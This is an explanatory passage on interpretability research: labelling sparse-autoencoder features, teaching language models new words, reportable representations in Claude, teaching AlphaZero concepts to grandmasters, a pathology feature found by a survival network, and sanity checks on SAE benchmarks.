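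Labels tend to capture a feature's general theme and miss its boundary. Biohub notes that a small dictionary may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. The label "metal-binding site" fits all three of these, so it can't distinguish them. A labelling model can avoid this by comparing inputs that activate one feature with inputs that activate its nearest neighbour but not the feature itself. The resulting label, such as "like feature 12, but only at the end of a helix", is useful only to someone who knows feature 12. If one feature has absorbed part of the other, the contrast may also describe how the SAE happened to divide them.

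A longer description can include both the theme and the exceptions, so it will often score better than a short label. But a better score isn't evidence that the feature is a single concept. "Bruises or stem shadows" would fit the manager's first feature perfectly, even though it describes two different things.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued for coining words largely because a new word takes up no more room than a code and can be used in sentences. But a new word means nothing until someone has learned it. A later experiment tested whether a language model could learn new words, and whether it could then explain them.

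### Teaching a language model a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new token to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The researchers copied the new token's embedding from an unrelated word, then trained only that embedding.

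Each training prompt was an ordinary question followed by a request for a certain kind of answer, with the new word in place of the adjective. It came with one answer that showed the concept and another of the kind Gemma usually gives. Training made the first answer more probable, both relative to the second and relative to its probability before training. The researchers did this for seven concepts, using 700 questions with three answers each, and tested the words on 100 other questions. They measured how much of the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers each word reproduced:

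gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for one of the words averaged 1.2. That word closed 98% of the gap, shortening Gemma's answers to about two sentences.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what the words meant, which they call self-verbalization. Sometimes they asked for synonyms. They also asked it twelve open questions, such as what characterises responses of this kind, and had Gemini-2.5-Flash turn the replies into one long description. Gemma had never seen a definition of the words, so its answers might have been made up. To check, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description and measured the gap again. They call this plug-in evaluation.

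| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The first synonym Gemma gave closed only 25% of the gap on average. Long descriptions did far better and came close to the new words, but scores above 100%, where the answers overshot the training examples, slightly inflate their average. Capping every score at 100% gives averages of 90% for the new words and 78% for the descriptions.

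Overshooting matters because plug-in evaluation shows that a description has the measured effect, but not that it has the same meaning. For example, the description of wrong answers included instructions for Gemma to reply with a random word or string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. This scores well because gibberish is certainly not a correct answer, but few people would describe a wrong answer that way.

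The description for frequent use of "like" failed, even though the concept is easy to state in English. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemma often used "like" in its replies, and that Gemini picked up on this pattern instead of finding a description of it. A model's failure to explain a word is therefore weak evidence that the concept can't be put into words.

Some of the synonyms also seem to come from the starting embedding. The word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these synonyms closed more than 5% of the gap.

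### Synonyms that only machines share

Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the new word that meant a one-sentence answer. The request "Give me a lack answer" is ungrammatical in English, but when Hewitt and colleagues added it to their questions, Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe with a "lack answer", Gemma reduced the method to "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The effect was even stronger in Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been trained on the new word. The median length of its answers fell from 37 sentences to 4.

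Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the same effect on models as another word but seems unrelated to it when people read the two. Another example is "unrivaled", which closed 25% of the gap for flattery. Gemma also produced "record" as a synonym for the one-sentence word, but it closed none of the gap, so not every out-of-place noun shortens answers.

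The concept behind "lack" is brevity, which people know well. Only the word's connection to brevity is unfamiliar, and a person can learn it from the previous paragraph. But a researcher who saw a feature labeled "lack" would probably look for texts about shortages. If one model writes the labels and another checks them, labels with such words could still score well, because both models may share the association.

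The seven concepts and five more from AxBench all have ordinary English names. On four of the five AxBench concepts, the new word did about as well as an explicit description. The researchers also tested a harder case, a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Few people could judge this property by reading. Gemma learned the word together with words for short answers and answers with many numbers. It succeeded on 67% of questions, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

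Brevity may explain part of this success, since 63% of those answers were also short. Hewitt and colleagues point out that Gemma did not simply shorten its answers when asked for ones that were both probable and full of numbers. However, only 24% of those answers were more probable than the reference.

The researchers defined this property themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works on a concept discovered inside a network. To test that, someone could train a word on texts that strongly activate an SAE feature no existing word matches. People could then use the word in prompts before they understood it. Because the word would be a list of numbers, they would have to learn its meaning from Gemma's explanation or from Gemma's answers to those prompts.

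### What a model can put into words

Such an explanation can cover only what the model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the reportable part of the activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the distinction between reportable and unreportable activity to one in people, who can describe an image that comes to mind but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

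For each token, the researchers found the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They began by calculating

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the activation at position *t* in the layer under study, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the final layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in *h*(final, *t*′) changes with each number in *h*(*t*). It is averaged over 1,000 texts to capture a general readiness to output a word rather than the circumstances of one text. Multiplying an activation by *J* and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues call this the J-lens. Only about 25 of its directions are strongly active at once, and the J-space is the set of activations that combinations of so few directions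 can form.

To test whether the model's reports depend on the J-space, researchers recorded its activation after a request of the form "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the result into the part that 16 J-lens directions could reconstruct and the remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance.

They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another, such as soccer for rugby, using either the J-space part or the remainder at the same overall strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and in none when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

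Some of this follows from how the researchers chose the directions, since a J-lens direction is by definition one that affects the model's words. The reasoning experiments are more informative. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, but it answered 6 after the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in its activations. Across 90 questions with an unspoken step like this, swapping the J-space part of the activation for that step changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, while swapping the rest of the activation did so in 28%.

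The model also uses information that is not in the J-space at the time. When it continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Changing the J-space numbers from the forties to the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same change altered the answer from 46 to 65.

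A model may rely on a concept that it can't report in answer to one question but might report in answer to another. Researchers who ask a model about a new word should therefore vary their questions, and shouldn't treat a blank or confused reply as proof that the model lacks the concept. The other 93% of the variance belongs to the model's representations of concepts that have names, so it isn't a set of unnamed concepts.

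The J-lens also resembles the ESMC labels, since it always produces a ranked list of tokens. A concept without a word might appear only as a few related words, or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the basic version covers only single tokens and describe extensions for longer words and phrases.

Whether people can name a concept doesn't depend on whether the model can report it. For example, "characters per line" describes in plain English something the model tracked without putting it into its J-space. Someone could have written that label by comparing inputs, without asking the model. If comparing inputs doesn't produce a label either, a person who wants to learn the concept has to start from examples.

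## Teaching people a concept that has no name

Chess players often learn from examples without a definition. A coach picks a theme, such as giving up a piece for an attack, and sets puzzles on it until the pupil starts to find the right moves. Schut and colleagues used the same approach to teach grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, because they had no adequate descriptions of those concepts.

### Finding a direction in AlphaZero

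AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network computes a probability for each legal move and a value for the whole position. The search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations, called lines, and chooses the most promising one.

Schut and colleagues compare the line that the search chose with lines that it explored and rejected. If AlphaZero chose a line because it contained more of some concept, some direction in the activations should be higher along that line. They look for the smallest set of weights *v* that meets this condition:

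minimise |*v*₁| + … + |*v*ₚ|

such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

*z*⁺ₜ is the activation after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a rejected line. For a concept that the chosen line avoids, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality. They also add rejected lines that branch off at later moves, which leaves fewer directions that fit. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

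As written, the condition also holds when every weight is zero, so a working version has to require a minimum gap. Suppose that gap is 1 and the layer has two neurons. The activations are (2, 1) and (3, 1) along the chosen line, and (1, 1) and (1, 2) along the rejected one. The weights (1, 0) give 2 and 3 for the chosen line and 1 and 1 for the rejected one, which meets the requirement. Smaller weights would not, so the solution gives the second neuron a weight of zero.

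Unlike an SAE, the method uses a kind of label, which comes from AlphaZero rather than from people. AlphaZero's choices sort the activations into two groups, much as human labels do for a probe, so the method can find only concepts that help to separate chosen lines from rejected ones.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) also tried the optimisation on concepts that people had labelled. They measured how often a direction ranked a new position with the concept above one without it, which guessing would do half the time. At the layer they used most, directions for types of piece were right 99% of the time, and directions for concepts built into the chess program Stockfish, such as king safety, were right 76% of the time. Adding the direction for a strategic theme to the activations could also improve AlphaZero's choice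 of moves in puzzles on that theme. So the method can find directions that AlphaZero uses, though these tests cover only concepts that already have names.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, Schut and colleagues compared its final version with one rated 75 points lower. They kept 3,974 positions where the two versions chose different moves and searched these for concepts.

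Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Directions that apply to only one position arise because an activation at the most-used layer has 16,384 numbers, while one position gives at most a few dozen inequalities, so a great many directions satisfy them all.

The teachability filter removes directions that don't carry over to other positions. Schut and colleagues collect positions whose chosen and rejected lines satisfy the inequalities for the same direction, and call them prototypes. They then use an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, choosing one that already plays chess but picks the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

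They train the student on some of the prototypes to match the final version's move probabilities, by minimising the sum over those positions of

Σ π(*m*) log[π(*m*) / σ(*m*)]

where π(*m*) is the probability that the final version gives to move *m*, and σ(*m*) is the student's. If the final version gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the student has them the other way round, the sum is about 0.83. It falls to zero when the two agree. The test is how often the student then picks the final version's move on prototypes it hasn't seen.

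Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less. In the examples Schut and colleagues show, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes taught a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of AlphaZero's ordinary training. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than those trained on random positions. So part of the benefit must have come from prototypes being better teaching material in general, not from the particular concept.

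This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty filter then compared the rest with games between people. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and the same number from grandmasters' games. The activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The positions were about equally varied, so the difference arises inside the network.

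They then measured how well the main directions of each set of games rebuild a concept's direction *v*:

novelty = ‖*v* − best match from *k* human directions‖² − ‖*v* − best match from *k* AlphaZero directions‖²

For example, suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the only human direction is (1, 0) and the only AlphaZero direction is (0, 1). The errors are then 0.64 and 0.36, so the novelty is 0.28. A concept passed if its novelty was above zero for every *k* tested. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

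The novelty filter is weaker evidence of novelty than its name suggests. The candidates came from AlphaZero's games, which probably makes them easier to rebuild from those games than from grandmasters' games. The filter is also based only on what grandmasters have played, and a player may understand an idea well but seldom reach a position that calls for it. It would help to extract directions from grandmasters' games in the same way and count how many pass the filter.

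### The test on four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all former or current world champions. Each worked at home and spent two hours on a set of puzzles, writing down a move and the reasoning behind it. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and two more hours on new puzzles for the same concepts.

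Schut and colleagues tested each player on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept before the lesson and about four after it. They assigned the puzzles to the two sets at random and didn't tell the players which puzzles shared a concept. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written reasoning was wrong.

| Player | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson | Change in percentage points |
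|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together the players solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. (For the fourth player, Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16.) Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

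The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which is too small to be consistent with their own counts. Scores rose for eight concepts and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. The standard error is smallest, at about 0.32, if there were five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one and two losses of one. The average gain would still be more than twice that, but this calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent when only four people took part. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

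There was also no control group for the grandmasters. Some of the student networks trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions. The players may just have got used to the kind of puzzle. They may also have learned to distrust the obvious move, which would help with any position chosen because AlphaZero's move is hard to find. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think players this strong are less susceptible to it because they look for non-obvious moves anyway. Without labels, a general lesson like this would also have been easier to learn from a dozen positions than three or four separate concepts. Schut and colleagues call the study "preliminary" and a proof of concept, which seems right.

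### Solving a puzzle and having the concept

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first. Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then goes to e3, but the pawn move has weakened Black's king position. In one continuation, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn hadn't moved.

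Players have long known that they can provoke a weakness in this way. A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, therefore questions whether the grandmasters learned much about concepts. It argues that people often recognize a familiar idea on the board but reject the move because they miss something several moves later. AlphaZero calculates more, so it can identify when the idea works. If that is right, the grandmasters already had the concept but had not calculated far enough to use it.

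The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. We can't tell from this result which of the two explanations is right. Schut and colleagues admit it may not be clear what the positions have in common. They looked for links between the concept and named ones, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But their method linked 29% of all possible pairs of concepts, so we can learn only a little about an unfamiliar concept from its link to a familiar one.

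The players' comments show interest more than understanding. They called some moves "something new" and "not natural", and one wrote that an idea was "quite hard to spot". After seeing AlphaZero force a draw, another player objected that this was "practically definitely a wrong move", because Black could have played on without risk and waited for a mistake. AlphaZero trained against itself, so its training did not specifically reward positions in which a person is likely to make a mistake.

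Measuring agreement with AlphaZero can therefore underestimate what a player knows. In another position, several moves were about equally good, so a sound answer could count as a mistake. Schut and colleagues also report in the 2023 version that players often wrote down AlphaZero's move after the lesson and then chose a different one. They suggest that the players may have learned the concept but trusted their usual strategies more.

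A more direct test would adapt Laina and colleagues' learnability task to chess, so that a player picks which of two new positions shows the concept instead of finding a move. Being better at calculating moves would then give no advantage. The two positions would have to be similar in difficulty and in the pieces on the board, or the player could use those differences to choose.

### Tumour cells next to fat

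In medicine, researchers can check a taught concept against evidence other than the output of the network it came from. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict which patients would die of the disease. They trained it on microscope images of tumours and records of how long the patients survived, but did not specify which tissue features to use.

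The network predicted five-year survival with an AUC of 0.70 in one group of 1,239 patients and 0.69 in a later group of 738. It added to the predictions doctors could make from nine standard facts, such as the patient's age and how far the tumour had spread. These facts explained only 18% of the variance in its scores, so it was relying largely on something else.

Wulczyn and colleagues divided the images into small patches and clustered the patches into 200 groups. The embeddings they used for clustering came from a separate network that measures how similar two images look, not from the survival network. The clusters can therefore show which visible patterns go with a high score, but not whether the survival network has a single unit for any of them.

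The amount of each cluster in a patient's slides explained 73% of the variance in the scores in the earlier group of patients and 80% in the later one. Ten clusters alone explained about 60%. Patches in one of these ten had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest cluster and 1.03 for patches in which the tumour had invaded blood or lymph vessels, a recognised danger sign.

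Three pathologists reviewed sample patches from this cluster and found small clumps of abnormal tumour cells next to a large amount of fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named the pattern the tumour adipose feature. The table compares how well the amount of this feature alone predicts survival with how well the whole network does.

| Patients | AUC of the network (95% interval) | AUC of the tumour adipose feature (95% interval) |
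|---|---|---|
| Earlier group, 1,239 people | 0.698 (0.660–0.729) | 0.661 (0.629–0.694) |
| Later group, 738 people | 0.686 (0.638–0.723) | 0.682 (0.641–0.734) |

The feature predicted survival even among patients whose tumours had all reached the same recorded depth, which suggests that it does more than restate the depth doctors already measure. This check matters because fat lies around the bowel, so tumour cells beside fat may only mean that the tumour has grown through the bowel wall.

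### Whether people see the same feature

Five people then looked at 200 patches and marked whether each contained the feature. An answer counted as correct if it matched the clustering. The three people who weren't specialists in tissue pathology were right 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5% of the time, and the two pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time. Recognising the feature evidently doesn't take years of medical training.

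The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the patches, more often than either agreed with the clustering. If that figure covers the same 200 patches, one pathologist made 26 errors, the other made 19, and they disagreed on 13 patches, so both disagreed with the clustering on the same 16 patches. They may have learned a slightly different concept from the cluster's, perhaps one closer to the words "tumour cells next to fat", and it isn't necessarily a worse one. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that pathologists could refine such clusters into better-defined features.

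The percentages would be more informative with the share of patches that contained the feature. If half did, two people guessing would agree 50% of the time. If a tenth did, two people who each said yes to a random tenth of the patches would agree 82% of the time, so 93.5% would be less impressive.

Marking a patch is also easier than scoring a patient, whose slides contain thousands of patches. In 2021 software did the counting, and Wulczyn and colleagues wrote that whether pathologists' own scores predict survival still needed testing. A follow-up study tested this in 2023. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* cites it as confirming that pathologists can learn and score the feature and that the feature is related to prognosis. The 2026 meta-analysis *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* adds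 that patients' risk was higher when the feature was widespread than when it was confined to one place.

In the year that Wulczyn and colleagues published their feature, a separate group of pathologists described a similar feature they had found with a microscope. They used the name SARIFA for areas where tumour cells touch fat cells, with no connective tissue or inflammation between them. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* explains that a colorectal tumour counts as positive if at least five of its cells touch fat, and calls the two features "very similar but not identical".

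The two groups reached the cluster by different methods, which makes it much more likely to reflect something real about the disease. Their agreement also means that people could find the concept without a network, but pathologists had lacked a reason to pay attention to it. The evidence on SARIFA is limited, since all the studies in the 2026 meta-analysis looked back at old cases instead of following new patients.

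### Faces and judges' decisions

The tumour adipose feature was easy to describe once someone had seen the patches. Researchers can also ask ordinary people to describe a feature and then test that description separately. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) did this in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* for judges' decisions about whom to jail. According to a summary of the study, these were decisions about whether to hold defendants before trial in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina.

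An algorithm trained to predict these decisions from the defendant's police photograph alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in them. For example, if everything known about a case explained 20% of the variation in decisions, the photograph would explain up to 10%.

An algorithm that predicts judges' decisions from photographs of faces doesn't show which features of the face matter. It could be using age, sex or skin colour, among other things. So Ludwig and Mullainathan altered images of faces in ways that changed the algorithm's prediction, and asked people what the altered faces had in common. The answers included how well groomed a face looked and how heavy it was. They could then have people rate real photographs for these qualities and test whether the ratings predicted judges' decisions.

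These ideas came from a supervised predictor. Ludwig and Mullainathan chose the outcome in advance, and the algorithm learned whatever in the photographs predicted it. But they didn't specify the quality that people eventually described. The packing-house manager could do the same with a network that predicts rot. She could alter photographs of apples to raise the predicted risk, then ask her graders what has changed. They might describe the mottling even if no one had found a feature for it.

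Testing the names against real decisions guards against descriptions that sound plausible but have nothing to do with the prediction. It doesn't show that judges respond to grooming. A badly groomed defendant may also be homeless or have been arrested in the middle of the night, and the judge may be reacting to that. To separate these effects, researchers could show judges case files that differ only in how well groomed the defendant's face is.

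Ludwig and Mullainathan claim that the procedure is general and could work on satellite images, phone records or headlines. Like HypotheSAEs, though, it can produce only concepts that someone can describe. It uncovered a connection between jailing and being "well groomed", a concept people already had a word for.

### Learning, agreement and prediction

Only the chess study tried to teach something that the researchers couldn't describe well. It is some evidence that experts can learn from such examples, but it doesn't show whether two people would learn the same thing, because the players mostly studied different concepts. No one measured whether the players won more games afterwards.

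The evidence for the tumour adipose feature is much stronger. People recognised it in new images and mostly agreed about it, and the feature predicted survival. But "tumour cells next to fat" describes it well, and the people who marked the patches could have relied on that description. Ludwig and Mullainathan's study is about prediction, and it didn't need to teach participants the concept because they already knew what a well-groomed face looks like.

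So the evidence is weakest for the concepts that are hardest to name. The manager could fill part of this gap with a cheap experiment. She would give half her graders photographs sorted by the mottling feature and the other half photographs sorted by an unrelated feature, without telling anyone what to look for. All the graders would then sort the same new photographs into mottled and sound, but they would know the two piles only as A and B. If the graders who had seen the mottling examples matched the feature and the others didn't, the examples must have taught them something. If those graders also agreed with one another when their sorting differed from the feature's, as the pathologists seem to have done, they would share a concept of their own. And if the apples in pile A rotted sooner, that concept would be useful even if none of the graders could describe it.

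## Checking that an unfamiliar feature is real

A successful lesson doesn't show that a feature is real, because the manager's graders could learn to sort photographs by a smear on the camera lens as easily as by anything about the apples. "Real" can also mean that the feature is more than a by-product of the method that found it, that the network uses it, or that it tracks something outside the network. These claims need separate tests. A feature for the smear could meet the first two conditions and still reveal nothing about apples, and a feature could predict rot even if the network doesn't use it.

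An unknown concept and noise can look equally meaningless to a person, so researchers can't check an unfamiliar feature the usual way, by asking whether it makes sense. Automated descriptions don't help much either. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that the usual scores mix up the quality of a feature with the quality of the sentence describing it.

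### Whether the method would have produced it anyway

A dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that look meaningful by luck. One way to find out how many is to train SAEs that are unable to learn properly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using dictionaries of 73,728 features. The researchers restricted either the encoder weights, which determine when each feature is active, or the directions:

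- The frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random starting directions and learns only when to use them.
- The soft-frozen SAE can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
- The frozen-encoder SAE keeps random encoder weights and learns only its directions and the thresholds for activity.

GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE. The researchers scored each description in the usual way, using 100 texts, half of which activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.5. Descriptions averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, though the study's abstract gives 0.87 for the baselines. One description from the restricted SAEs was "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

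The table shows three other measures, averaged over three training runs. The probing measure is how well the best single feature detects a named concept. The editing measure is how well a change to the features alters one fact, such as which country a city is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
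| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every metric. The frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on probing, and the soft-frozen SAE comes closest on editing. Across all their models and baselines, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

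The description scores need similar care because they depend on when a feature is active, which the soft-frozen SAE learns freely. Its score of 0.88 therefore shows that good descriptions are no evidence of good directions, but not that random patterns of activity look meaningful. The SAE with the frozen encoder tests more directly whether random patterns look meaningful, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That is still enough to matter to someone who has picked one promising feature from thousands. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs in general.

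Another control randomises the network rather than the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often get description scores similar to those from trained models. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter relays that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted this result but thought it was partly due to how the descriptions were written and scored. The commenter wasn't surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. Features from the scrambled protein model in InterPLM fit that view, since they matched single amino acids but no Swiss-Prot concept.

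Trained SAEs have also clearly beaten random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares an SAE of 131,072 features with a random dictionary of the same size on a matching task. The researchers decided in advance that the SAE had to be significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 comparisons, and they conclude that its success came from the learned features. The random dictionary used about as many features per token on average as the SAE, but it was handicapped because 11% of its features were never active in the sample used to set it up.

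### How far to trust the benchmarks

Small differences between such scores mean little if the scores are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, tracked the scores of other SAEs during training, and trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features.

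Two measures, both based on removing one concept from the activations without disturbing others, failed badly. At some settings their scores fell during training, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. One of them, spurious correlation removal, ranked a perfect SAE, built from the known features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The most reliable measure was a version of probing that uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, but even it did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs.

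Chanin estimates that two description scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. By that standard, the trained SAE's lead over the soft-frozen one is probably real but very small. But the estimate covers only randomness in the scoring, and Korznikov and colleagues got their description scores from a single training run.

The artificial features couldn't be used to check the description and editing scores, because both scores need concepts that have names. So nobody knows how well these scores track the quality of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), even for familiar concepts.

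All these scores also describe whole dictionaries. To test one feature, a researcher can run the same search in several control dictionaries and check whether the best feature in them does as well as the candidate. She should compare the candidate with the best control feature rather than a typical one, because she also chose the candidate for being the best.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether the effect of removing a feature carries over to its match in another training run, and applies controls to individual features. One control uses SAEs with frozen random directions. The study also describes a copy of an SAE in which the encoder weights have moved from one feature to another. Every feature in the copy has exactly the same direction as its original but is active on different inputs. Two features from different runs can therefore be quite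 different even when the cosine between their directions is 1.

### Whether the network uses it

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the feature and run the rest of the network again. Ablation removes the feature from an activation *x*, and amplification adds more of it:

ablation: *x* − *zv*

amplification: *x* + *av*

Here *z* is the feature's strength on that input, *v* is its direction, and *a* is an amount the researcher chooses. Nearly any change to an activation affects the output, so researchers need to compare the candidate feature's effect with that of matched controls, which are other features active about as often and as strongly. If removing the controls changes the output as much, the candidate's effect isn't unusual.

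*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests how often a strong association survives this comparison. The researchers trained SAEs on two small language models. They used 60% of the texts for training, 20% to find the next word most strongly associated with each feature, and the remaining 20% for ablations. A feature passed if removing it made the model worse at predicting its word than at predicting other words:

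*S* = (Δ*L*word − Δ*L*other) / standard error > 1.96

where Δ*L* is the rise in prediction loss. (The loss on the word itself also had to rise.) Of 405 strongly associated features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of their matched controls. The association was therefore informative, but more than half of the features had no detectable effect specific to their word. Some of those effects may have been too small for the test to detect.

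This formula can't be applied directly to an unnamed feature, because there is no word to put in it. If the researcher replaced "positions with the word" with "inputs where the feature is active", every feature would appear to have a specific effect, because removing a feature whose strength is already zero changes nothing. She has to compare the candidate with control features that are active on the same inputs, or choose the inputs by something independent, such as whether the apple later rotted.

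An association may not even show the direction of an effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the strongest association barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making "Turkish" less likely.

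They chose this example after seeing the results, but the overall pattern supports it. They estimated the effect of removing each feature from the gradient ∇*f*, which the TCAV score also uses:

change in output ≈ −*z*(*v* · ∇*f*)

When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient estimate got the sign of the effect right in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions based on association. The gradient takes one extra calculation per input, so a researcher can use it to rank thousands of features and then test the most promising by removing them.

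### Features that match but never activate

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* compares the two kinds of evidence in a small artificial network where the right answers are known. The network stores 22 patterns in eight neurons. A pattern counts as recovered if some SAE direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring sign. The causal test then removes the matching feature and checks whether that pattern's output falls more than the other patterns' outputs.

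In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 best matches had no causal effect, but the text identifies only one of the 17 as having met the 0.90 standard for recovery. The abstract therefore overstates the result when it says this of up to 77% of recovered features. A more controlled rerun gives better figures. In the degraded SAE, 3 of 18 recovered features were never active when their pattern was present. The same was true of 2 of 22 in the well-trained SAE, both of which had cosines above 0.999.

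The two failures in the good SAE occur because some of the network's patterns come in pairs that point in opposite directions. The SAE learned one direction for each such pair, and because feature strengths can't be negative, the feature is active for only one of the two patterns. Removing the feature has no effect on the other pattern, but pushing an activation backwards along the feature's direction produces that pattern in the output.

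Amplifying a direction therefore shows only that later layers respond to it. To show that the network relies on the feature, a researcher has to remove it while the network processes ordinary inputs that activate it. A similar audit of an SAE for GPT-2 found matches for only 7 of 83 named concepts, and one of the seven was never active. That sample is too small to give a rate for real models.

### Association, selectivity and causal relevance

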